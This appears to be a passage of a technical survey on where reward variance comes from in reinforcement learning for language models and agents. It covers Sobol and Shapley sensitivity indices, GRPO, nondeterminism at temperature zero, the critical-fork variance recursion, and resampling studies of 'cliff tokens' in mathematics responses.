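In the main chemistry example, the policy picks a catalyst, a base, an aryl halide and an additive for a reaction. The reward is the yield predicted by a model trained on 30% of 4,599 measured reactions. The policy's variance across reward models was about 71 at the catalyst step and 179 at the additive step, so the study advises chemists to trust the catalyst and test the additive. These figures are raw variances, and the policy chooses among 24 additives but only 4 catalysts. If each figure sums the variance over all options, the larger number of additives could explain the gap. The polynomial also fitted worst at the additive step, where its 95% intervals covered 77% of the results from separate test policies, compared with at least 97% at the other steps.

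The experiment closest to a language model used a small recurrent network that writes arithmetic with 17 tokens, scored by a reward model trained on only 20 labelled examples. The average level of the reward accounted for most of the variance at early tokens, and the spread of the reward across problems became more important at later tokens. This result is tentative because the two components captured only 24.4% of the variation between reward models, and the 95% intervals covered 68% of the test results.

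A single training run uses one reward model, so uncertainty about the reward model causes no variation between the run's rollouts, and the policy learns whatever errors the reward model contains. More labels would reduce this uncertainty, and the sensitivity indices can help identify which labels to collect. The problem is smaller in RLVR, where a program checks the answer.

### What a turbulence controller responds to

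A coarse-grid simulation of the atmosphere cannot represent small eddies, so it needs a formula for their effect on the larger flow. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets the coefficient of such a formula while the simulation runs. The controller's inputs are the entries of the enstrophy spectrum, which measures how much rotation the flow contains at each length scale. Its reward rises as this spectrum gets closer to the spectrum of a far more detailed simulation.

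After training, the study computed first-order and total Sobol indices of the coefficient for each length scale in four test flows. The largest scales had the highest indices, followed by the smallest scales that the grid can represent, while those in between had little effect. This makes physical sense because the large scales hold over 92% of the kinetic energy and the smallest ones exchange energy directly with the eddies that the grid leaves out.

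The indices show what the trained controller responds to, assuming the coefficient is a fixed function of the spectrum. During training, the controller drew its actions at random from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. Those draws let the algorithm compare one coefficient with another, so a forecast of training would need them as inputs. Reinforcement learning can change how the controller responds to a flow, but not how easy the initial flow is. Neighbouring scales in a real flow probably also vary together, in which case the earlier warning about correlated inputs applies.

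### Four sources of variation in answers about brands

Language models' answers to a question can vary with token sampling, the question's wording, its language, and the model used. In *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, Żatuchin (2026) set out to separate these four sources. He asked three models about 20 brands from Central and Eastern Europe in eight languages, using 15 prompts, and collected 12,933 usable answers. A classifier scored each answer's sentiment from −1 to 1.

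The design is crossed, meaning that every brand appears with every language, model and prompt. The score of one answer is then a sum of effects:

$$y = \mu + \beta_{\text{brand}} + \lambda_{\text{language}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{prompt}} + \text{interactions} + \varepsilon$$

Each term after the overall mean $\mu$ is a random effect. For example, the analysis treats the eight languages as a sample from a wider population of languages and estimates how much scores vary across it. The residual $\varepsilon$ isolates the variation due to resampling only when the same model receives the same request more than once, so Żatuchin repeated three of the prompts about five times for every combination of brand, language and model.

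On those 7,173 answers, resampling accounted for 34.8% of the variance and language for 32.0%. Another 29.6% came from particular combinations of brand, language, model and prompt, leaving under 4% for brand, model and prompt on their own. The language share corresponds to a first-order Sobol index and the resampling share to a total index.

These components determine where extra queries help most. Suppose the aim is to rank the brands by their average scores over $n_L$ languages, $n_M$ models, $n_P$ paraphrases and $n_R$ repeats. The error variance is

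$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{BL}}{n_L} + \frac{\sigma^2_{BM}}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{BP}}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{n_L n_M n_P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_L n_M n_P n_R}$$

The first three terms are interactions of brand with language, model and paraphrase. The fourth covers the remaining differences between combinations, and the last is resampling. Extra repeats reduce only the last term, whereas an extra language reduces three terms.

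Żatuchin started from a common design of one language, one model, five paraphrases and five repeats, which takes 25 queries per brand and has an error variance of 0.00616. Resampling contributes only about 0.0006 of that, so unlimited repeats could remove no more than a tenth of the error variance.

| Extra queries spent on | Queries added | Error variance afterwards | Reduction per added query |
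|---|---|---|---|
| Five more repeats | 25 | 0.00587 | 0.000012 |
| Five more paraphrases | 25 | 0.00491 | 0.000050 |
| Two more models | 50 | 0.00450 | 0.000033 |
| Three more languages | 75 | 0.00154 | 0.000062 |

A later revision of the study undermines the result for languages. The classifier rated 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative, but only 77 of the 11,313 answers in the other seven languages. Removing English cut the total variance by 65%. Żatuchin now warns that the difference may come from the classifier, which its developers tuned on tweets, rather than from the answers. The finding that repeats bring diminishing returns is more secure, because it follows from the formula. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the same statistical theory, notes that agreement between runs on one prompt and one model generalises only to that prompt and model.

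The paraphrase result may not generalise either. Prompt wording had almost no effect of its own in the brand study, but the repeated answers covered only three wordings, and the classifier rated 91.9% of all answers as exactly neutral. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found a much larger effect when language models rewrote 1,000 complaints and an automated system assigned each version a probability of financial compensation. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47.1% of the variance between versions of the same complaint.

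Extra repeats are a poor way to rank brands, but GRPO cannot work without them. The prompt, its language and the model are all fixed within a GRPO group, so resampling is the only one of the four sources that can make the rewards differ. The policy does not control how a user phrases a request, so training cannot reinforce a paraphrase that happens to score well. Developers can include several paraphrases of each task in the training set, which may teach the policy to handle them all equally well.

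### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Resampling has larger consequences when a model acts over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

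A combination's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 1, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This deviation is small because averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation. If the tasks vary independently, the average variance within a task is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11. The total variance of the outcome is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so roughly half of it is within tasks, where GRPO can use it, and the rest comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. This is a rough estimate, since ten runs can estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter.

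The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A group of five attempts would therefore contain both a success and a failure on 37.4% of tasks, and GRPO would learn nothing from the other 62.6%. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in a simpler scaffold called nano-agent, the share of mixed groups was 27.1%.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs on the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1, the median was token 5, or 0.5% of the way through the run. In all the pairings they examined, the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the run.

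They argue that small early differences grow into different strategies, and trace one case in detail. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B shared their first 93 tokens. One then planned to "search for the Paginator class" and looked in a single file, while the other planned to "check the Django source code" and searched a whole directory. The first run inserted new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

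The case is suggestive, but an early split is weak evidence about which decision mattered. Two sampled runs usually diverge at one of the first tokens where the model has a real choice, even if both options mean the same thing. The model then makes many more choices in each run, and any of these could have determined the outcome. An experimenter would have to run many continuations of each version and compare their success rates to find out whether token 94 was decisive. A later section covers this method.

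Sampled tokens meet both conditions for learning, since they differ between rollouts and the policy sets their probabilities. But some of the spread between runs may come from variation in how tools behave, which the study does not measure separately. If a tool is unreliable, training can at most teach the agent to choose a better one.

### What remains random at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate sampling, but the agents' scores varied about as much as before. Across the six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.5 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.0 to 1.8 at zero. With only ten runs each, the apparent increase could be chance. Runs did stay identical for longer at temperature zero. In nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9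 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. The two runs that split at token 94 were also at temperature zero.

To isolate the effect of batching, Thinking Machines sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that give the same result at any batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

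*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tested how often rounding reverses a near-tie by comparing a small model's next-token predictions when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions (about 0.2%), and in all 62 the two leading logits differed by less than 0.05. The paper cites earlier measurements on larger models, in which 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed. At a constant rate in that range, the median first difference between runs would fall between about token 53 and token 231, so rounding alone could plausibly account for much of the early divergence at temperature zero.

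Long responses have many near-ties between candidate tokens, and one changed token can alter everything that follows. When Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 under their twelve hardware and batch settings, its responses differed across settings on over 90% of the problems in the common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a common scale for such effects. A system's background temperature is the sampling temperature at which an otherwise repeatable system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal temperature of zero. The pilot experiment compares systems by how often repeated answers match exactly, which captures variation in wording but doesn't show whether that variation affects success.

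Reinforcement learning can reinforce a token that a rounding error happened to select, but not the error itself, which depends on the hardware and on what else is in the batch. If a rollout succeeds after rounding has decided between two nearly tied tokens, GRPO raises the probability of the chosen token, and later errors of the same size may no longer reverse the choice. Rounding probably adds little exploration during ordinary training, though, because a sampler at a normal temperature already picks each of two nearly tied tokens about equally often.

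Other kinds of training can make a model less sensitive to rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* added a penalty for small gaps between the top two logits during supervised fine-tuning. Token changes fell by 35%, and the share of responses that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and compute the updates with another. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that numerical differences can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical model weights. The update then treats the rollouts as samples from a slightly different policy than the one that generated them. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through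 training without a correction for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when the engineers reweighted the data to correct for the mismatch, or when they made the two programs agree exactly.

An analysis of the policy's choices before training would not predict such a collapse, so a fair test of the three forecasts needs a training setup that removes or corrects for the mismatch.

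## Critical forks: return variance as a sum over decisions

When a model only writes text and the arithmetic is exact, two rollouts on the same prompt can earn different rewards only because their sampled tokens differ. All of the reward variance therefore comes from particular positions in the text, and *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) derives how much comes from each. The paper offers proofs but no experiments, so its advice on training is untested.

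### Policy variance

The policy variance of a state is the variance of the expected reward over the actions the policy might take there:

$$\sigma_\pi^2(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)^2\right]$$

The two forms agree because advantages average to zero. Li calls a state a critical fork if its policy variance is at least $\tau$, a threshold the analyst chooses.

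Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used nearly the same measure but gave every action equal weight, much as Morris screening does. Suppose one of two actions guarantees success (a return of 1), the other guarantees failure (a return of 0), and the policy takes the good one once in 1,000 attempts. The variance is about 0.001 when actions are weighted by the policy's probabilities and 0.25 when they are weighted equally. Equal weights suited their maze, which had four possible moves, but would suit a language model badly because most tokens in its vocabulary make no sense at any given position.

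To see how policy variances add up, apply the law of total variance to the next action:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s_t) = \sigma_\pi^2(s_t) + \mathbb{E}_{a_t}\left[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In a deterministic environment, the state and the action fix the next state, so the last term is the average variance that remains at $s_{t+1}$. The same step then applies to $s_{t+1}$, and so on to the end of the rollout, where the reward is known and no variance remains. The result is a sum over steps:

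$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_\pi^2(s_t)\right]$$

Each state contributes to the return variance its policy variance multiplied by the probability of reaching it. For the three-choice policy, this gives the same split as before, with 0.04 from the approach and 0.05 from the execution.

If the environment is random, each step has an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s_{t+1}}\left(V(s_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

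This environmental variance measures how much the expected reward depends on the environment's response to an action. Suppose an agent always calls the same tool, which works half the time, and the agent succeeds exactly when the tool works. The reward variance is 0.25, but the policy variance is zero at every decision because the agent never varies its behaviour.

The recursion predates its use on language models. *RUDDER* (2018) traces a version to a 1982 paper by Sobel, and *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) gives one with separate terms for the policy and the environment. Pan and Schölkopf's *Skill or Luck?* (2024) offers a more intuitive view of it. The paper writes a rollout's return (its total reward) as the value of the starting state, plus the advantages of the actions taken (skill), plus the effects of the environment's random responses (luck). Each skill or luck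 term averages zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add.

### Ruling out positions from token probabilities

Measuring policy variance requires many continuations from each state, but Li proves an upper limit that requires none. It starts from a limit on the advantage of any action when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

$$|A(s,a)| \le 1 - \pi(a \mid s)$$

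An action that the policy takes 99% of the time cannot be more than 0.01 better or worse than average, because it makes up nearly all of the average. Squaring these limits and averaging them over the policy's actions gives the dispersion bound:

$$\sigma_\pi^2(s) \le 1 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$$

The right-hand side, called the dispersion, is the probability that two independent draws from the policy give different actions. If this probability is below $\tau$, the state cannot be a critical fork. Calculating it requires only the next-token probabilities, which the model already produces.

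Dispersion never exceeds entropy measured with natural logarithms. About half the positions measured in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* had an entropy below 0.01, so a threshold of 0.01 would rule them out without any extra rollouts.

We cannot use the bound to confirm that a position matters. For example, the earlier agent, which always searches but uses one of eight phrasings, has a dispersion of 0.875 and a policy variance of zero. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 also cannot exceed 0.25, so the bound gives no information once the most likely token's probability falls below about 85%.

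A threshold can also discard too much. With $\tau = 0.01$, it would rule out the action that guarantees success but occurs once in 1,000 attempts, because the dispersion there is only 0.002. It would also discard a thousand positions that each contribute 0.0002, even though together they would account for 0.2 of the reward variance. An analyst can guard against this by adding up the dispersions of the discarded positions along each rollout. The average of those sums is an upper limit on their combined contribution.

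### The discovery budget

Li next asks how many actions the policy must sample at a state to find one with an advantage of at least $c$. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ can reach $c$:

$$\Pr(A \ge c) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + c^2}$$

The average number of draws per find is the reciprocal of this probability, so it is at least

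$$1 + \frac{c^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that 1% of the time the policy takes an action that guarantees success, and otherwise it fails. The policy variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the good action has an advantage of 0.99. The formula gives $1 + 0.99^2/0.0099 = 100$ draws, which is exactly right for an action with a probability of 1%.

With more than two actions, the formula's minimum number of draws can be far too low. Suppose a policy splits nearly all its attempts evenly between actions with success rates of 30% and 70%, but once in 1,000 attempts takes an action that always succeeds. The two common actions produce nearly all of the policy variance, which is about 0.04. The rare action has an advantage of about 0.5, so the formula gives a minimum of about 7 draws, but finding that action takes 1,000 on average. Li recommends using the formula, with $\tau$ in place of the unknown variance,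 to decide how many branches to sample, which could easily miss the best action in this example.

Li also gives another limit, which is often stricter on hard problems. If the policy succeeds with probability $V$, at most a fraction $V/c$ of its draws can have an advantage of $c$ or more. At a success rate of 1%, it takes at least 50 draws on average to find one with an advantage of 0.5 or more. This is one reason training stalls on prompts the policy almost never solves, which a later section covers.

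### Evenly split choices and rare good actions

For a choice between two actions, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the less common one and $\Delta$ the difference in their expected rewards. The policy variance is

$$\sigma_\pi^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

Different forks can have the same policy variance. An even split between two actions whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points has a policy variance of 0.01, and so does a 1% chance of taking an action that always succeeds when the alternative always fails.

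Li treats these as two types of fork with different remedies. At an evenly split fork, the policy tries both actions within a few attempts, and training mainly has to make it choose the better one consistently, so Li suggests allowing larger policy updates. At a fork with a rare good action, the policy takes about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to find it, and training then has to preserve that success despite the policy's strong preference for the usual action.

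Entropy distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the even split and 0.08 bits for the 1% choice. Li proves that, for two actions, policy variance and entropy together determine both $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$.

Variance and entropy do not indicate which action is better. A policy that makes the right choice 99% of the time has the same variance and entropy as one that makes it 1% of the time, although the first has almost nothing left to learn. Average reward distinguishes the two. Differences in wording can also cause misclassification. If an agent searches the web only 1% of the time and otherwise answers from memory in one of eight equally likely phrasings, its entropy is about 3 bits. Li's rule would classify this as an evenly split fork even if searching were the rare good action.

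### Ten necessary choices

Li's main example is a chain of choices in which any wrong choice ends in failure. If there are ten choices and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8, it succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, and the reward variance is 0.096.

All ten choices affect the success rate equally, since raising the probability of choosing correctly at any one of them from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 10.7% to 12.1%. But they contribute very unequally to the variance. Before the first choice, the chance of success is 10.7%. The right choice raises it only to 13.4%, because nine more choices follow, and the wrong one lowers it to zero. Before the tenth choice, the chance of success is 80%, and the choice changes it to either 100% or zero. Only 13.4% of rollouts reach the tenth choice, but it still contributes more variance than the first because it changes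 the chance of success much more.

| Choice | Rollouts that reach it | Policy variance | Share of return variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.003 | 3.0% |
| Fourth | 51.2% | 0.011 | 5.9% |
| Seventh | 26.2% | 0.042 | 11.5% |
| Tenth | 13.4% | 0.160 | 22.4% |

Each choice contributes 1.25 times as much as the one before. The dispersion is 0.32 at all ten forks, so next-token probabilities do not show this pattern.

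These shares have a simple connection to Sobol indices. Treat each choice as an independent draw, made whether or not the policy gets that far, so that the reward is 1 only if all ten draws are right. The first-order index of any choice is then

$$S = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.8^{9})^2}{0.096} = 3.0\%$$

and its total index is

$$S_T = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9}}{0.096} = 22.4\%$$

The first figure is the first fork's share and the second is the last fork's, but both indices are the same for all ten choices.

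The match follows because the recursion assigns each choice the variance it explains beyond the choices before it. The first choice has none before it, so its share is the variance it explains alone, which is the first-order index. The last choice gets the variance that the other nine leave unexplained. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives this as an equivalent definition of the total effect. If the policy made the same ten choices in reverse order, the current first choice would get its total effect and the current last choice its first-order index.

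A measure called the Shapley effect removes this dependence on order. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes it as an input's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The choices in the chain are symmetric, so each has a Shapley effect of 10%. This lies between the two Sobol indices, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) shows that this is always true when the inputs are independent.

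Shapley effects are harder to compute for a language model. Ten choices have 3.6 million possible orders, although an algorithm can sample a subset. Most orders also require redrawing an early token while holding the random numbers for later tokens fixed, so the result can depend on the sampler, as it can for single-step Sobol indices. The recursion avoids this dependence on the sampler.

The recursion's shares still poorly predict where training changes the policy in this chain. Suppose each choice has its own adjustable logit. The expected gradient at a fork is the probability of reaching it, times 0.8 × 0.2, times the difference in expected reward between the two branches. For the first choice this is 1 × 0.16 × 0.134, and for the last it is 0.134 × 0.16 × 1, so both are 0.0215. The other eight choices have the same gradient. Policy variance depends on the square of the difference in expected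 reward, so early forks contribute less to it than later ones.

A forecast based on the recursion would therefore predict about seven times as much change at the last choice as at the first, even though the expected changes are equal. Total Sobol indices would give the right answer here. The example shows that variance shares can mislead, but it doesn't show how a real language model's updates would be distributed, because a real model uses the same parameters at every position.

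### The cost of estimating an early fork

The advantage of the right first choice is 0.134 − 0.107 = 0.027. To estimate it from ordinary rollouts, an analyst would average the rewards of rollouts that made this choice and subtract the policy's average reward. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the noise is much larger than the difference. Li calculates the number of rollouts at which the standard error equals the advantage, assuming the policy's average reward is already known. For a fork where the right choice has probability $p$ and later leads to success with probability $P$, the number is

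$$n = \frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2 P}$$

This is about 161 rollouts for the first of ten choices and about 1.4 million for the first of fifty. The number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of remaining choices. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rollouts.

Branching at the fork and comparing the two branches directly takes fewer rollouts. The wrong branch always earns zero, so the analyst only has to detect that the right branch sometimes succeeds. For the same precision, this takes about 6 rollouts of the right branch with ten choices and 56,000 with fifty. Branching reduces the rollouts needed by a factor of 25 in both cases, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

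How the analyst allocates rollouts also matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, study estimates of the advantage of a single thought (one step of reasoning). They prove that sampling more thoughts cannot reduce the error variance below a nonzero minimum, whereas sampling $M$ continuations of each thought reduces the variance in proportion to $1/M$.

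Li's proposed solution is a critic, the second network for estimating $V$ that GRPO drops. A critic can learn the value of one state from its prediction for the next, without waiting for a complete success each time. But if it predicts values directly, it must be extremely precise. At the first of fifty choices, the advantage is less than 0.000004, so an error of 0.01 would swamp it. Predicting the logarithm of the value turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

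$$\log V(s_j) = \log p_j + \log V(s_{j+1})$$

Each right choice then changes the prediction by the same amount, 0.22 in this example, however many choices remain. Li predicts that critics of this kind should perform best on long tasks.

The prediction faces two difficulties in Li's example. The wrong branch has a value of zero, which has no logarithm, so a practical critic would need a positive minimum value. It would also need training data from late states, and only about one rollout in 56,000 reaches the last of fifty choices. A critic could learn more efficiently from such data, but the data would have to come from elsewhere, such as rollouts started partway through a solution.

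Two recent methods address parts of the problem without testing logarithmic values. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) starts from a similar concern, that a critic can predict overall returns well but miss small differences between actions. Its critic also predicts the probability of eventual success, and the method improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points on agent benchmarks. *FOCUS* (2026) branches from the states where branching is expected to reduce the critic's error most, then trains the critic on the results. It beat the strongest alternative by 7.2 points on a web research benchmark. Li similarly recommends using branches to supply the critic's training targets.

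### Separating policy variance from environmental variance

For an agent that uses tools, the environmental term can be large. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) saved states in a survival game and ran seven continuations of 20 steps from each. Differences between first actions accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in results with a strong policy, compared with 40.5% with a weaker one. The rest came from the game's randomness and later actions combined. When all seven continuations had the same environmental randomness, the gap between the best result and the average fell by about 69%.

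Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured something similar for a 2-billion-parameter language model handling simulated customer requests. For each of 16 tasks, he used eight fixed schedules of tool failures and ran the agent eight times under each schedule. The schedule explained 33–38% of the reward variance before training and 44–53% afterwards. He had chosen the failure rates to make luck matter, so these percentages are not typical of tool use.

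Sakib's split and Li's recursion can give different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent chooses a safe tool or a risky one with equal probability. The safe tool always works and the risky one fails half the time. Li's recursion accounts for the agent's choice first, which attributes 33% of the variance to the policy. Sakib's split accounts for the failure schedule first, which attributes 33% to luck and the other 67% to the policy, including the interaction between choice and luck. Any report of how much of an agent's variance is luck therefore needs to state the method used.

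Sakib could hold the failures fixed because he controlled the simulator. Without that control, an analyst cannot tell from a single run of each action whether one did better than another by chance, and so has to run each action repeatedly from the same state. Li considers how many repetitions this takes to be the most important open problem in the analysis.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, answer part of it. Policy variance is the variance of a conditional average, which is also the numerator of a Sobol index. The obvious method draws actions from the policy, runs $N$ continuations of each, and takes the variance of the averages. They show that the result is too high by an average of

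$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s) - \sigma_\pi^2(s)}{N}$$

because noise makes the averages differ even when the actions are equally good. At the first fork of the ten-choice chain, eight continuations per action would give an average estimate of 0.0145, five times the true value of 0.0029.

Li's detection procedure lists candidate tokens, weights them by their probabilities, and corrects this error by subtracting an estimate of the noise. If the overall average is computed from the same continuations, part of the noise cancels and the correction is too large. With eight continuations of each branch at the first fork, the noise adds 0.0023 but the correction subtracts 0.0116, so the estimate averages −0.006. The procedure would then tend to miss early forks.

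Zhang and Chen also report that the mean squared error of the standard nested method falls in proportion to $T^{-2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of runs, so four times as many runs reduce the typical error by 37%. With pick-freeze designs and one of Zhang and Chen's corrected methods, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/T$, so four times as many runs halve the typical error.

These rates apply to a single state, so they do not show how much sampling it takes to search hundreds of positions for the few that exceed a threshold. Estimating the environmental term also takes another level of sampling, because the analyst must draw several responses to the same action and run several continuations from each response.

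Even a clean separation may not improve training much. Sakib trained agents with the same failure schedule for every rollout in a group, which removes the schedule's contribution to the differences in reward. Their final success rate averaged 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with independent failures. However, one of the three pairs of training runs showed no gain in average performance over training, so the result did not meet his preregistered criterion.

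## Finding decision points by resampling

To find the decision points in a real response, researchers keep the text up to some position (the prefix) and have the model regenerate the rest many times. If nearly all the continuations end the same way, little is left to decide after that prefix, but if they end differently, some later choice still matters.

Resampling from a single prefix shows how much of the outcome is still undecided, but it does not locate the decisions, because the remaining reward variance is a sum over all the later ones. To locate a decision, an analyst has to compare neighbouring prefixes. If the success rate is 69% just before a token and 34% just after it, the token has an advantage of −0.35.

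### Sampling error and cost

A success rate estimated from $N$ continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, 64 continuations give an error of 6.25 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has an error of 8.8 points, so a token that changes the success rate by 5 points is lost in the noise.

Sampling $N$ continuations from every position in a response of $T$ tokens means generating about $NT^2/2$ tokens, since the average continuation is about $T/2$ tokens long. For a 1,000-token response and 64 continuations per position, that is 32 million tokens, as many as in 32,000 ordinary responses of that length. Doubling the response length quadruples the number of tokens.

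In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested responses in this way at every token. They took one response from each of seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to each of 230 mathematics problems. The work took 4,047 A100 GPU-hours. A response to a grade-school problem from the GSM1K benchmark took about half an hour of that time on average, and one to an AIME 2025 competition problem took seven and a half hours.

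### Tokens after which success drops

Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff token if the estimated success rate falls by more than a threshold when the model writes it:

$$\hat{p}_{t-1} - \hat{p}_t > 0.1 + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}_t$ is the standard error of the difference. With 64 continuations per position, the threshold lies between 18 and 24 points, depending on the two rates. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 responses. In one response, Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Most continuations from that point gave a wrong answer.

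Of the responses with a cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. On one AIME problem, the success rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, though neither token was where the model made its arithmetic error. The rate recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

To check that the drops were real, Ko and colleagues took the first cliff in each incorrect response and sampled 64 new continuations from just before it and 64 from just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% of those from after it. The new samples matter because a search through thousands of noisy estimates will pick out some drops that are due only to chance.

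Many of the cliffs are probably false alarms of this kind. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the model gave the token a probability above 99%. But such a token can lower the success rate by at most one point, because of the limit on advantages in the previous section. A measured drop of 18 points or more must then be sampling error, unless the continuations were drawn from a different distribution than the original response.

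| Model | Deterministic share of cliffs | Drop in new samples, GSM1K | Drop in new samples, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 15 points | 12 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 18 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 2 points | 15 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 25 points | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 37 points | 27 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 27 points | 32 points |
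| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 32 points | 20 points |

The new samples fit this explanation. Every cliff showed a drop of at least 18 points when Ko and colleagues first detected it. On MATH500, the average drop in the new samples was only 9 to 15 points for the four models with the most deterministic cliffs, compared with 20 to 32 points for the three Llama models. Each average covers only 4 to 31 responses, so the individual figures are rough.

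The expected number of false alarms is also high. While the true success rate stays near 50%, the test flags about three tokens in every 1,000 by chance. If false alarms are equally common at all kinds of token, they make up roughly two-thirds of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B and an eighth for Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama models' cliffs are therefore much better evidence that a single token can decide an outcome.

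False alarms may also explain why a coarser search seemed to miss so many cliffs. Ko and colleagues found 40.7% of the cliffs when they compared success rates only at every fourth token, and 34.5% at every 32nd token. They attribute the misses to drops that the model quickly recovers from. But a false drop comes from an error in a single estimate, and a coarser search skips most estimates, so some of the missed cliffs may not be real. An analyst who starts with a coarse search and then samples heavily around the largest changes may miss fewer real cliffs than these figures suggest.

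Neither search can find decisions on problems that the model almost never solves. In 30 incorrect AIME responses from Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate stayed below 5% throughout, so it could not drop by 18 points. Such problems may have a token that would have raised the success rate, but resampling the model's own responses is unlikely to find it.

### Large and small jumps in entropy

Using entropy to choose which positions to test takes much less compute. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the increase in entropy from one position to the next, because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. They generated one solution to each MATH500 problem and chose five positions from the 10% of positions with the largest increases and five from the 10% with the smallest. They then resampled the rest of the solution 16 times from each chosen position.

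Continuations from the large jumps differed more. Their normalised edit distance, which measures how many tokens must change to turn one continuation into another, averaged 0.287, compared with 0.216 for the small jumps. On average, 16 continuations produced about 10 different final answers (63%) after large jumps and 7.5 (47%) after small ones.

The continuations varied a lot even after the smallest jumps, because resampling redraws every later choice as well as the token at the cut. An earlier cut also leaves more choices to redraw, so a strict comparison would need cuts at similar depths. And a wide range of answers doesn't show that the choice at the cut affects the success rate, because the answers could all be wrong.

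Zhou and colleagues also checked directly whether the positions were decision points. They were building a sampler that repeatedly cuts a solution and rewrites the rest, and they wanted it to cut at decisions. They had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the text around each cut without seeing the entropy or how the sampler had chosen the position. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled a cut as a decision point if the solution could have taken a different approach or a different substantive step there.

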